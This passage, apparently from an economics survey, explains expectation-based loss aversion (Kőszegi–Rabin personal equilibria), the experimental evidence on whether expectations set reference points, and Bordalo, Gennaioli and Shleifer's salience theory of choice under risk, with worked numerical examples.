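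A person who can foresee all this might as well adopt the plan she likes best among those she would carry out, called the preferred personal equilibrium. Carrying out either plan as expected produces no gains or losses, so her utility is 5 − p if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. She therefore plans to buy at any price up to 5. Similarly, whenever the menu and its options involve no uncertainty, the preferred plan maximizes consumption utility, and loss aversion has no effect on what she does.

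Uncertainty about the price can also eliminate multiple equilibria. In an earlier version of the theory, *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2004) show that adding a chance of a lower price can leave never buying as the only equilibrium. If she knows in advance that the mug will cost 5.50, or that it will cost 7.40, both buying and not buying are equilibria. If the two prices are equally likely, never buying is the only equilibrium. If she plans to buy at both prices, she will pay at most 7.10 because 7.40 compares poorly with 5.50, so she won't buy at the higher price. If she plans to buy only at 5.50, she expects to buy half the time and will pay at most 5, so she won't buy at the lower price either.

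### Deciding early, late or by surprise

The definition of personal equilibrium holds the reference point fixed while the person considers changing her mind. That makes sense when she decides shortly before the outcome, as with insurance on a rented car. Many decisions come much earlier, such as choosing a home insurance policy for the coming year. By the time anything happens, she has got used to the policy she chose, and her choice has become her reference point. For these cases Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), add the choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, in which F satisfies

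U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′) for every F′ on the menu

They also consider surprises, where the person formed her expectations before she had any idea that she would face the choice. Their example is a 50% chance of losing 100 dollars, which she can insure against for 55. For someone with the mug owner's parameters, the highest premium she will pay depends on when she decides:

| When she decides | Highest premium |
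|---|---|
| By surprise, having expected to lose nothing | 50 |
| At the last minute, having known the choice was coming | 60 |
| Long in advance | 75 |

When the choice is a surprise, paying the premium feels like a loss, just as losing the 100 dollars would. If she expected to pay the premium, paying it doesn't feel like a loss, but going uninsured exposes her to one. Committing in advance makes her even more cautious, because she can also avoid the disappointment that comes with expecting a gamble. At a premium of 70 dollars she would be better off insured, but she won't buy the insurance unless she commits in advance. If she only planned to buy it, she would be tempted at the last minute to go uninsured for the chance of saving the money.

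All three premiums come from one function, U(F | G), with the same η and λ, and Kőszegi and Rabin stress that the equilibrium concepts are not different theories of what people prefer. Comparing decisions made at different times can also separate η from λ, which the mug prices could not do. Someone with η = 0.5 and λ = 2.5 has the same mug prices as the mug owner and pays the same premiums when the choice is a surprise or is made at the last minute, but she would commit to at most 68.75 in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin combine choices made in advance with choices made by surprise to recover the whole utility function from behaviour.

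### Whether a function from context to choice survives

If the context f leaves out what the buyer expected, personal equilibrium alone does not give a function c(A, f). At 6 dollars it allows both buying and not buying, so neither choice could be evidence against it. It rules out only refusing the mug below 3.33 dollars and buying it above 7.50 dollars.

One remedy is to treat her expectation, q, as part of the context. The mug formula then gives a single answer at every price, apart from ties. This works when the choice surprises her, because q was settled beforehand. When she sees the choice coming, though, q depends on what she is going to choose, and nobody records q.

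The other remedy is a selection rule. Under preferred personal equilibrium, she chooses the best of the plans she would carry out, so her choice depends only on the menus she might face and their probabilities. Under the choice-acclimating version, she chooses the best option assuming she will get used to it, so her choice depends only on the menu. Under each rule, her choice is again a function of these inputs, except when two options tie for best. Neither rule guarantees that the function exists or is unique in complicated settings. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, prove that a preferred equilibrium exists in a model of a financial market with several trading periods, but leave open whether there is only one. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, uses a reference point that maximizes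 a form of utility instead of an equilibrium in expectations.

If she knows the price, both selection rules have her buy the mug at prices up to 5 and sell it at prices from 5, so the difference between owners and buyers disappears. Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, points out that the endowment effect is a difference in behaviour between people with the same options, while in these models the options determine behaviour. Personal equilibrium without a selection rule can allow the gap if owners settle on the plan to keep their mugs and buyers on the plan to keep their money. But it can also allow the opposite, where owners expect to sell and accept 3.33, and buyers expect to buy and pay 7.50.

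Kőszegi and Rabin can reply that the experiments caught people by surprise. Students who had just received a mug probably expected to take it home, which puts them at q = 1 and the buyers at q = 0. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction depend on when each person started to think about the trade, a difficulty Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge. If a shopper has thought about a purchase for weeks, her reference point includes all the prices she thought possible. If she first considers it when she sees the price tag, her reference point includes only that price. An analyst who doesn't know when she started can still choose between these reference points after seeing what she does. The model therefore replaces a free choice of reference point with a narrower choice about timing. This is progress because an experimenter can control what people know and when, although such experiments have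 given conflicting results.

Preferred personal equilibrium restricts choices even if nobody observes people's expectations. Freeman (2017), in *Preferred personal equilibrium and simple choices*, shows that it is a special case of a procedure in which people first draw up a shortlist and then choose from it.

### Turning down a free chance of winning

The choice-acclimating version gives a unique answer at some cost in plausibility. Suppose someone can have, for nothing, a chance p of winning g dollars. If she accepts, she comes to expect it, and its value to her is

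pg × [1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)]

The second term in the brackets is the disappointment of not winning, minus the pleasure of winning. With η = 1, a 50% chance of 10 dollars is worth 2.50 dollars to the mug owner. It is worth nothing to someone with λ = 3. If λ is above 3, the chance has negative value, and she would rather not have it. This choice violates first-order stochastic dominance, because she rejects an option that might leave her with more money and can't leave her with less.

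The lower the odds of winning, the less loss aversion it takes for a person to turn down a free chance at a prize. A person with the average loss aversion in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis (a λ of about 2.9 when η = 1) would turn down a free chance whenever the odds of winning were below about 47%. Reducing η, the weight on gain-loss utility, hardly helps, because it would have to be below about 0.05 for a person to match the same average and never reject a free chance.

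Kőszegi and Rabin keep their model despite this prediction. They cite the suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off by making it harder to accept staying in prison. They also cite an experiment by Gneezy, List and Wu in which people valued some gambles at less than the gambles' worst possible prize. They add that people may accept a chance of winning because they don't foresee how it will raise their hopes. These are reasons to believe that some people sometimes avoid hope, but the formula implies that the average person would routinely turn down free lottery tickets.

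The problem does not arise in a personal equilibrium, whether or not it is the preferred one. The reference point stays fixed while she chooses, and more money is better for any fixed reference point, so she never turns down a free chance at more money. In this respect at least, personal equilibrium is the safer description, although it suits last-minute decisions rather than ones made long in advance.

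### The choice-acclimating model among theories of risk

Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, work out what the choice-acclimating version implies for choices between gambles. They fix η at 1, keep gain-loss utility linear and allow λ below 1. Under these assumptions, a person never violates dominance if and only if λ is between 0 and 2, so the mug owner's λ is just inside the limit.

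Within that range, the model coincides exactly with the overlap of two older theories that have nothing to do with reference points. In quadratic utility, a person gives a value to every pair of outcomes and averages over the pairs, weighting each by the product of the two probabilities. It is easy to see why the model belongs here, since it compares every outcome with every other. Rank-dependent utility weights probabilities in the same way as cumulative prospect theory, but without dividing outcomes into gains and losses. The link to this theory is less obvious. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that loss aversion has the same effect on her choices as the weighting function

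w(p) = (2 − λ)p + (λ − 1)p²

The mug owner treats a probability p as if it were p². She treats an even chance of 10 dollars as a 25% chance, which again makes it worth 2.50 dollars. Someone who dreads disappointment and someone who is pessimistic about her chances can therefore make identical choices over every set of gambles. An observer who knew what a person would choose from every menu still could not tell which of the two she was.

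Economists can also use the equivalence to test the model against old data on rank-dependent utility, which it fits poorly. With λ above 1, the weighting function underweights small chances of winning, whereas people usually overweight them. The mug owner would value a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 25 cents, while Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued it at 14 dollars. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the choice-acclimating version is meant for gambles that people have time to get used to, and many laboratory gambles end too quickly for that.

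The choice-acclimating model rests on the same intuition as the disappointment theories, but it agrees with Gul's theory, or with that of Bell, Loomes and Sugden, only when the person has no gain-loss utility and simply maximizes expected utility. It differs from Gul's theory in how it values mixtures of gambles. The mug owner is indifferent between 2.50 dollars for sure and an even chance of 10 dollars. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of the two she gets, and she learns the results of both the toss and any gamble only at the end. In Gul's theory, she would also be indifferent between this arrangement and 2.50 for sure. In the choice-acclimating model, the arrangement is worth only 1.88 to her, because there are more ways to be disappointed. Kawanaka (2023), in *Mixture Attitudes of Expectation-Based Loss Aversion*, finds an aversion to mixing under preferred personal equilibrium as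 well, without assuming a particular formula for utility.

Linear gain-loss utility also predicts implausible choices when stakes are large. Masatlioglu and Raymond study a person whose consumption utility makes her less averse to a given risk as she gets richer. They show that if she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever other gambles she faces over a wide range of wealth, she must also turn down a 99.46% chance of winning almost $100,000 with a 0.54% chance of losing $20,000. A curved gain-loss function can avoid this, but it loses the link with rank-dependent utility and can make violations of dominance more common. With a square-root gain-loss function, for example, any λ above 1 leads to some violations.

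### Gains and losses from news

In all these versions, people feel gains and losses only when the outcome arrives. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) extends the model to several periods and lets people feel gains and losses from news as well. In each period a person gets consumption utility, plus gain-loss utility from any change in her beliefs about what she will consume now or later. News about later consumption has a weight γ, usually below 1.

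They also change how she compares distributions. She compares the worst percentile of the new distribution with the worst of the old one, then the second worst with the second worst, and so on. If she compared every new possibility with every old one, she would feel gains and losses even when her beliefs had not changed. She chooses a preferred personal equilibrium by working backwards from the last period, keeping only plans she would still follow when the time came.

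Suppose she has an even chance of winning a mug in next week's raffle, and someone offers her a hint today that is right 75% of the time. The hint doesn't affect whether she wins, but it may raise her hopes before she loses. She wants it only if γ is below 0.5. If the hint were always right, she would want it whenever γ was below 1, because bad news would then hurt less in advance than at the draw.

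The timing of news also affects what people spend. If γ is below 1, someone who unexpectedly learns of a small windfall today spends all of it today, because extra consumption now is a bigger gain than better prospects for later. Someone who knew about the same money before she made her plans may spread it over both periods. The two have the same wealth and the same options, so a function that predicts their spending must include when each of them learned about the money.

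## Testing whether expectations set the reference point

People usually expect to keep what they have, so experimenters use a lottery to change what a person expects without changing what she has. If she then chooses differently, the status quo cannot explain the change. In most laboratory tests, people either work for uncertain pay or can swap an object they have just received.

### Working for uncertain pay

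Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, asked students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, a dull and useless task. After some practice, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes and then worked alone for as long as she liked, up to an hour, at 20 cents a table. One envelope entitled her to what she had earned, and the other to a fixed sum instead. She opened hers only after she stopped working. The fixed sum was 3 euros for 60 students and 7 euros for another 60.

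Without gain-loss utility, the fixed sum should make no difference to how much people work, provided that money and effort enter utility separately. One more table earns 20 cents with a 50% chance, so it is worth 10 cents on average whatever the other card pays. The fixed sum doesn't change the status quo either, since that is what people already had when they arrived, but it does change what they expect to earn. For someone with the mug owner's parameters, η = 1 and λ = 2, another table is worth 15 cents while her earnings are below the fixed sum, because it also narrows the gap between the two amounts she might receive. Once she has earned more than the fixed sum, another table widens the gap and is worth only 5 cents. If it would take between 5 and 15 cents to make up for the effort of one more table at that point, she should stop exactly at the fixed sum.

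Students stopped at 7.37 euros on average when the fixed sum was 3 euros, and at 9.22 euros when it was 7. In the 3-euro group, 15% stopped at exactly 3 euros, compared with 1.7% in the 7-euro group. In the 7-euro group, 16.7% stopped at exactly 7 euros, compared with 3.3% in the 3-euro group.

Abeler and colleagues also tested whether students might have stopped at 3 euros because they kept reading that number. They gave 60 more students one card that paid their earnings and another that paid their earnings plus 3 euros. The instructions mentioned 3 euros just as often, but working more no longer changed the size of the possible loss. Only 3.3% of these students stopped at 3 euros.

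This control does not rule out the possibility that students took the fixed sum as a hint about how much the experimenters expected them to earn. A payment that replaces earnings is a clearer hint than a bonus on top of them. The economists Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster raised this objection, and Heffetz gives it considerable weight in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (2018). Heffetz also reports that a replication with 318 people found a statistically insignificant effect, only 36% as large as the original.

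A cleaner design offers everyone the same fixed sums and changes only the odds. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues used it for three of their groups in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017). People had a 50% chance of receiving their earnings and otherwise got either 14 dollars or nothing, with the chance of 14 dollars set at 1/8, 2/8 or 3/8. If expectations set the reference point, loss-averse people should work more as that chance rises. Instead, effort fell sharply between 1/8 and 2/8, then rose at 3/8 to slightly above its level at 1/8. A status quo reference point also fails to explain this pattern, because it predicts no change in effort.

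### Swapping an object

In the exchange design, a person receives an object and learns at once how likely it is that she will be allowed to swap it later. She owns the same thing whatever the odds. Suppose the object is a mug worth 5 to her, and she has a 10% chance of being allowed to swap. Under preferred personal equilibrium, someone with λ = 2 plans to swap only for something worth more than 7.50. With a 90% chance, she plans to swap for anything worth more than 6.11, because the plan now leaves her less unsure what she will take home. People with a low chance of being allowed to swap should therefore choose to keep their objects more often.

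Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave 45 people a mug each and tossed a coin in front of them to set their chance of being able to swap it for a pen at 10% or 90%. In the 10% group 77% kept the mug, compared with 43% in the 90% group. With so few people, the margin of error on this 34-point gap is roughly 27 points either way. In an earlier version of the experiment, they did not tell their 63 subjects that the odds were random, and the result reversed, with 38% keeping the mug in the 10% group and 71% in the 90% group. These subjects may have taken a low chance of swapping as a sign that the mug was worth less than the pen.

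Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested expectations without ownership. A coin toss assigned each person a mug or a pen. She then had either a 1% or a 99% chance of choosing between the two, and otherwise received the assigned object. Among 102 people, the toss shifted choices towards the assigned object by 17 percentage points in the 99% group but by only 8 points in the 1% group. If expectations set the reference point, the shift should have been larger in the 1% group, whose members were almost sure to get the assigned object. A second experiment with 434 people found no clear effect of the toss or the odds.

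For the 2014 published version, Heffetz and List also ran experiments with odds of 10% and 90%, in which they told people the assigned object was theirs to take home. The toss again tended to matter more when people expected to choose freely, though the difference was not significant. Their sample of 560 was large enough to rule out an effect as big as Ericson and Fuster's 34 points.

*Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility* (Smith 2018) reports an experiment in which 65 students had either a 10% or a 70% chance of winning a water bottle. They drew marbles to determine whether they won, and then got a surprise opportunity to buy or sell the bottle. If the losers still compared outcomes with what they had expected before the draw, those with better odds should have offered more. For an item worth 5, someone with the mug owner's parameters would pay 3.50 after a 10% chance and 4.50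 after a 70% chance. The losers offered $4.12 on average after a 10% chance and $4.22 after a 70% chance, while winners who had had a 70% chance asked for $7.30.

Ownership clearly mattered in this experiment. The evidence that earlier expectations had no effect is weaker, because only 29 people were buyers and their offers varied so much that a one-dollar difference could easily have gone undetected. The losers may also have got used to losing before they named a price.

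### Letting the odds sink in

Quizzes showed that most people in Heffetz and List's experiments understood their odds, but Heffetz suggests that beliefs must also sink in before they become a reference point. Ericson and Fuster explained the odds aloud, on screen and with graphics, while Heffetz and List explained them only on paper. In 2010, Kahneman wrote to Heffetz that a set of instructions was "almost ridiculously complicated" and that no psychologist would consider it a good way to manipulate expectations.

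Heffetz therefore ran two new exchange experiments with 480 people, who had a 1/6 or 5/6 chance of being able to swap. Most of them first rolled a die 18 times and coloured a square blue for each 4 and red for any other number, which let them experience the odds they faced. A control group coloured squares for even and odd numbers instead. The table combines these experiments with Heffetz and List's most similar ones, for a total of 822 people. It shows how many percentage points the coin toss shifted choices towards the assigned object.

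| | Swap unlikely | Swap likely |
|---|---|---|
| No practice, or practice with other odds | 7 | 21 |
| Practice with the actual odds | 20 | 2 |

Practice with the actual odds reversed the pattern to match the theory, and the difference between the two rows is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). But the reversal is surprisingly large. Under preferred personal equilibrium, raising the odds from 1/6 to 5/6 should only lower the mug owner's threshold for swapping from 7.50 to 7.00, and should have no effect on someone with λ = 3. Heffetz also tried similar exercises in two effort experiments with 247 people, but they made no significant difference.

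The idea is plausible, but it adds an input that nobody knows how to measure except through its effect on choices. How a problem is presented may matter in other ways too. In *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, März (2016) found that a simple change in framing altered people's reference points by changing when they first focused on the decision.

In an experiment on prices, Ericson and Fuster found that people who were more likely to keep a mug asked 38 cents more for it, though this difference was significant only after they transformed the prices and controlled for how much people valued a pen. A replication with 262 people also found a difference in the predicted direction, but published accounts disagree on the p-value. Heffetz gives 0.055, while Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give 0.005 and a difference of 95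 cents.

Rutledge and colleagues adapted this experiment to test the comparison effect, in which expecting a different amount of money changes the price a person will accept. They gave 90 students in Sydney a mug and asked for their lowest selling price. There was a 90% chance that the student would have to sell the mug at a fixed price, which was 10 cents for one group and 6 Australian dollars for the other. Someone who expects 6 dollars will feel a loss if she keeps the mug and doesn't get the money, so she should accept a lower price. The 6-dollar group asked for 0.79 to 1.19 dollars less, depending on the statistical method, but the difference was not significant. The theory predicts a difference of about 1.75 dollars for someone with the group's median loss aversion.

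Rutledge and colleagues calculated that they would have needed over 1,400 people to detect such an effect reliably, so their result is weak evidence either way. They doubt that students failed to absorb the odds, because students spent 20 to 30 minutes reading the instructions, answering eight quiz questions and thinking about their price. They had also measured each student's loss aversion with gambles and expected students with a higher λ to respond more strongly, but they found no consistent relationship.

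### Why gain-seeking people should react the other way

These predictions all assume that λ is above 1. Brown and colleagues' average of about 2 is consistent with many people having a λ below 1, which makes them gain-seeking: they give more weight to gains than to equal losses. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of earlier studies in which 22% of subjects were gain-seeking on average, and surveys of the general population in which the share reached 59%. If gain-seeking people respond to expectations in the opposite direction, the two groups' responses could offset each other in an average over everyone.

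This is because a loss-averse person dislikes a gap between two amounts she might receive, while a gain-seeking person likes it, since getting the larger amount would please her more than getting the smaller one would hurt her.

For their effort experiment, Campos-Mercade and colleagues paid people to transcribe lines of blurry Greek text. Each person had a 50% chance of receiving 20 cents per line and otherwise got either 20 dollars or nothing. In the High condition, the chances of 20 dollars and nothing were 45% and 5%, and in the Low condition they were 5% and 45%. As long as she would earn less than 20 dollars, one more line is worth

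10 × [1 + 0.4(λ − 1)] cents in High
10 × [1 − 0.4(λ − 1)] cents in Low

With λ = 2, these values are 14 and 6 cents, so she should work more in High. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 12 cents, so she should work less there.

In their exchange experiment, people in the Low condition could keep an object or swap it for another. In High, there was a 50% chance that they would have to swap whatever they chose, so trying to keep the object left them unsure which one they would get, while agreeing to swap guaranteed them the other one. Under the choice-acclimating version of the theory, someone with λ = 2 and a mug worth 5 would try to keep it in High only if the other object was worth less than 1.67. Someone with λ = 0.5 and the same mug would try to keep it if the other object was worth less than 8.33. In Low, both would take whichever object they valued more.

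### Measuring λ before changing expectations

Campos-Mercade and colleagues first measured each person's λ in the same kind of task. In the effort experiment, 500 students in San Diego said how many lines they would transcribe at each of 30 piece rates. Ten were certain, and the other 20 were even chances of a higher or lower rate with the same average. Someone with λ = 2 treats an even chance of 10 or 30 cents a line like a certain 15 cents, so she offers less work than she would for a certain 20. Someone with λ = 0.5 treats it like a certain 22.5 cents, so she offers more work than she would for a certain 20.

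Campos-Mercade and colleagues could estimate λ for 453 of the students. It was above 1 for about 71% of them and below 1 for 29%, with a median of 1.66. But half of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from 1, and only 11% of the students were clearly gain-seeking. The estimates are therefore more informative about the group than about any particular student.

The exchange experiment had 1,024 subjects in Bonn. Each found one of two objects on her desk, for example a thermos rather than a picnic mat. She rated how much she liked and wanted each object and said which she would rather keep. The researchers inferred a higher loss-aversion parameter λ when she favoured the object on her desk more strongly than other people's ratings would suggest. On this measure, 76% were loss-averse and 24% gain-seeking, though the spread of the estimates depends heavily on an assumption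 about when people give two objects equal ratings.

A participant might favour the thermos because she likes thermoses, so the second part of the experiment used a different pair of objects. Participants who had started with the thermos and the mat were given a choice involving a USB stick and a set of pens. Liking thermoses would not predict how a participant's willingness to swap a USB stick depends on the odds.

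### Responses to higher expectations

In the effort experiment, people offered about 26% more work in High than in Low, and each unit of λ raised this response by about 10 percentage points. In the exchange experiment, 38% of people were willing to swap in each condition, so the average response was zero. But the response rose by 22 percentage points with each unit of λ. According to the fitted line, someone with λ = 1 was 12 percentage points less likely to be willing to swap in High than in Low, while someone with λ = 2 was 10 points more likely.

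An analyst who assumed that everyone was loss-averse would have concluded from the exchange experiment that expectations do not matter. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that the same mistake may explain the conflicting results of earlier studies. It may well explain some of the null results, but it less obviously explains the large effect that Ericson and Fuster found. Their small sample seems a simpler explanation for that.

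Inertia could explain only part of the exchange results. People who favour whatever is in front of them may dislike change, which would explain why those with a higher λ were less willing to swap in Low, but not why they were more willing than others to swap in High.

Even so, the theory does not fit all the results of the effort experiment. It predicts that gain-seeking people will work less in High, but on average they worked slightly more. People in general also responded less to the difference between the two conditions than their λ implied. Measurement error could explain both results, since it weakens any relationship with λ and means that some people with an estimated λ below 1 are really loss-averse.

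In the exchange experiment, the response changed sign at a λ of about 1.5, but the theory predicts a change at 1. Random error in λ is a less convincing explanation here, because a fitted line passes through the averages whatever its slope. The average response was zero and the average λ was 1.49, so the line has to cross zero near 1.5. The estimates of λ may all be too high, or gain-seeking people may respond more strongly than loss-averse people, which would be consistent with the theory in this design.

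The choice-acclimating version also predicts that λ makes no difference in Low and that about half the people swap, since the experimenters assigned the objects at random. Only 38% were willing to swap, and the share was lower among people with a high λ. Personal equilibrium without a selection rule allows this, but so does a reference point that depends partly on ownership, which would also fit Smith's results. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the status quo, attention and anchoring may all contribute.

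Past experience may also matter. In a field experiment with over 800 vending machines, Xu (2026) set different prices for three to six months and then charged the same discounted prices everywhere. Customers whose reference price was 10% higher because of past prices brought in 1 to 3% more net revenue. Xu treats this as an effect of past prices, but customers who had paid more probably also expected to pay more, so it may also be an effect of expectations.

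### A separate λ for each kind of decision

The students in the effort experiment also made 42 choices involving lotteries. The distribution of λ was much the same as before, with a median of 1.42 and 28% of people gain-seeking, but the students who were gain-seeking for lotteries were often not the ones who were gain-seeking for work. The correlation between a student's λ for lotteries and her λ for work was only 0.09, and her λ for lotteries did not predict how she responded to the High and Low conditions. Other studies comparing choices with and without risk have found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6.

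Noise may explain some of this gap, since the lottery estimates rest on only two switching points per person. But the estimates from work were also noisy, and they did predict the response. Giving each good its own λ, as Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory allows, would not help explain the gap, because gains and losses were in dollars in both tasks. Rutledge and colleagues also used gambles to predict a different kind of choice, and their failure to find a consistent relationship fits the same pattern.

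These results support a function c(A, f) in which λ depends on both the person and the kind of decision. Within one kind of decision, λ helped predict choices in situations that weren't used to estimate it, which is one of the tests of a stable function. But in the exchange experiment, λ and the condition together explained only about 2% of the variation in who was willing to swap. A person's λ also carried over from thermoses to USB sticks but not from lotteries to piece rates, so an analyst would need to know where one kind of decision ends and another begins, which the theory doesn't specify.

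## Modelling attention to salient payoffs

In salience theory, a person compares each outcome with what her other options would have paid in the same circumstances, rather than with a reference point as a loss-averse person does. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) assumes that large contrasts draw her attention and that she gives too much weight to the circumstances in which they occur. She therefore takes a risk when the possible win stands out and avoids it when the possible loss does. The context f consists of the other payoffs on offer, which an observer can usually see, unlike her expectations.

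### From contrasts to decision weights

The model starts from a list of states. A state is one way things could turn out, with a known probability and a payoff from each option. If a single coin toss decides two bets, there are two states, and if each bet has its own coin, there are four.

A salience function σ(x, y) measures how much a state stands out when one option pays x in it and the other pays y. Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the theory with

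σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a positive constant. By a property they call ordering, a state becomes more salient when the gap between its payoffs widens at either end. By diminishing sensitivity, it becomes less salient when both payoffs rise by the same amount. With θ = 0.1, a state with payoffs of 20 and 10 has a salience of 0.33, and one with payoffs of 110 and 100 has a salience of only 0.05. The signs of the payoffs make no difference in this formula. Someone who avoids a risk with gains therefore takes the mirror-image risk with losses, even if her utility is linear.

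She ranks the states from most to least salient and discounts each one according to its rank. The most salient state keeps its full probability, the next is multiplied by δ, the one after that by δ², and so on, with δ above 0 and at most 1. Strictly, she then rescales these weights so that they add up to 1. With two options, the rescaling is the same for both and doesn't affect which one she prefers. She takes the first option if

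sum over states of δ^(rank − 1) × probability × [v(x) − v(y)] > 0

where v is her utility from money. If δ is 1, she maximizes expected utility. The lower δ is, the more she neglects everything but the most striking contrasts. Bordalo and colleagues suggest values of about 0.7 for δ and 0.1 for θ, based on survey answers.

In those surveys, people chose between a sure amount x and a gamble with the same average that could leave them 20 dollars worse off. With linear utility, the model predicts that they gamble if

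(x + θ/2)(1 − 2π) > 20(1 − π)

where π is the chance of winning. If x is 20 dollars, they should almost never gamble, and if x is 100, they should gamble whenever π is below 44%. At least 70 people answered each of 35 such questions. When the chance of winning was 5%, only 20% of them gambled if the sure amount was 20 dollars, compared with 65% if it was 2,100. The trend fits the theory, but the cutoffs do not. With 100 dollars for sure and a 33% chance of winning, only 32% gambled.

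Salience also makes λ harder to estimate. Suppose someone is offered an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. Under the formula for σ, winning 200 stands out slightly more than losing 100. With δ = 0.7 and utility that is linear apart from loss aversion, she rejects the gamble only if her λ is above 2.86. If she weighted the states correctly, she would reject it with any λ above 2. An analyst who ignores salience and sees someone with a λ of 2.5 accept will therefore conclude that her λ is at most 2. Bordalo and colleagues also consider making losses more salient than equal gains. In that case, a person with δ below 0.5 could reject the gamble without being loss-averse.

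### The Allais paradox

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that expected utility theory cannot explain. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people choose between 2,400 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 2,500 with a 33% chance, 2,400 with a 66% chance and nothing with a 1% chance. Most take the sure sum. The second problem removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Most people now take the riskier option. An expected utility maximizer would not switch, because both options have changed in the same way.

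Suppose someone has δ = 0.7 and linear utility. In the first problem, the most salient state is the 1% chance that the gamble pays nothing while the sure option pays 2,400. It contributes −0.01 × 2,400 = −24 to the gamble's score. The next most salient is the 33% chance of getting 2,500 instead of 2,400, which contributes 0.7 × 0.33 × 100 = 23.1. In the remaining state both options pay the same, so it contributes nothing. The total is −0.9, so she takes the sure sum.

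The margin is thin. With linear utility, she would take the gamble if δ were above 0.73.

In the second problem, Bordalo and colleagues assume that people treat the two lotteries as independent unless told otherwise, so there are four states.

| Riskier lottery pays | Safer lottery pays | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.2178 | 1 | 544.5 |
| 0 | 2,400 | 0.2278 | 0.7 | −382.7 |
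| 2,500 | 2,400 | 0.1122 | 0.49 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4422 | 0.343 | 0 |

The riskier lottery scores about 167 higher. Both lotteries can now pay nothing, so choosing the safer one no longer avoids that outcome, and the 2,500 payoff stands out instead.

Now suppose that a single draw decides both lotteries. There is a 1% chance that the riskier one pays nothing and the safer one pays 2,400, a 33% chance that the riskier one pays 2,500 and the safer one 2,400, and a 66% chance that neither pays anything. Each lottery has the same probabilities as before, but the score is again −24 + 23.1 = −0.9, and she takes the safer lottery. *Axiomatic Salience* (Lanzani, 2019) illustrates the intuition with the extreme case of a person who looks only at the state with the biggest difference. When the lotteries are independent, that is the state where the riskier one pays 2,500 and the safer one pays nothing.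 When they are correlated, it is the state where the riskier one pays nothing and the safer one pays 2,400.

Prospect theory attributes the Allais paradox to probability weighting and values each lottery separately, so correlation between the lotteries' payoffs should not affect the choice. In salience theory, a lottery's value depends on the alternative it is compared with.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction in an online survey. When the payoffs were correlated in both problems, 73% of people took the safer option twice and 7% took the riskier option twice. Only 9% switched in the direction Allais described, and 11% switched the other way. When the survey stated that the lotteries were independent, 35% switched as the theory predicts. However, nobody's payment depended on these answers, and the correlated and independent versions looked different on the page.

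### Valuing an option alone or beside another

Salience theory offers a different explanation from Slovic's for preference reversals, in which people choose a safer bet but put a higher price on a long shot. In this theory, someone pricing a bet on its own compares it with having nothing, so its prize stands out. This inflates the price of a long shot most, because salience distorts small probabilities more than large ones.

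Suppose a long shot offers a 31% chance of 16 dollars and a safer bet offers a 97% chance of 4 dollars. With δ = 0.7, θ = 0.1 and linear utility, the long shot is worth 6.25 dollars on its own but only 3.96 next to the safer bet, which is worth about 3.90 either way. If this explanation is right, the reversal should disappear when people price the bets side by side. Among people who chose the safer bet, Bordalo and colleagues found average prices of 5.20 for the long shot and 4.60 for the safer bet when people priced them alone, and 4.10 and 4.30 when people priced them side by side. But each person priced each bet only once, so the experiment compares groups and does not show any individual changing her price.

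In 2013, Bordalo and colleagues extended the theory to consumer choice, with quality and price taking the place of states. A shopper compares each product's quality and price with the averages of the products on offer, and multiplies the weight on the less salient one by δ. Suppose a shop sells a mug worth 5 for 2 dollars and a better mug worth 7 for 3.50. The prices differ by a larger percentage than the qualities, so price is salient. With δ = 0.7, the better mug's extra quality counts for 1.40, which is less than the extra 1.50 it costs, so the shopper buys the cheaper mug. If both prices rise by 2 dollars, quality becomes salient. The extra quality now counts for the full 2 and the extra cost for 1.05, so the shopper buys the better mug.

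### Choices that go in a circle

If an option's value depends on what it is compared with, a person's choices from pairs may not fit any ranking. For example, suppose one lottery pays the number shown on a die, and a second, decided by the same roll, pays one more than the number shown, except that it pays 1 on a six. The most salient state is a six, when the first lottery pays 6 and the second pays 1. For a person with δ = 0.7, this state outweighs the five in which the second lottery pays 1 more, so she prefers the first. Shifting the payoffs by one more place gives a third lottery, and so on up to a sixth. She prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but she also prefers the sixth to the first, although all six offer the same chances of the same amounts.

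Bordalo and colleagues consider a similar pair of lotteries and assume that people notice the rearrangement and treat the two as identical. This is plausible, but the rule comes from outside the model, and they don't specify when people would apply it.

Other cycles remain under the extra rule. Let δ = 0.7 and θ = 2, and take a 75% chance of 10 dollars, a 7.5% chance of 100 dollars, and 7 dollars for sure. She chooses the 75% chance of 10 over the 7.5% chance of 100 because it is much more likely to pay. She chooses the 7.5% chance of 100 over the sure 7 because the prize of 100 stands out. But she chooses the sure 7 over the 75% chance of 10, because the risk of getting nothing stands out, while 10 dollars hardly stands out next to 7. Assigning one number to each option cannot reproduce these three choices.

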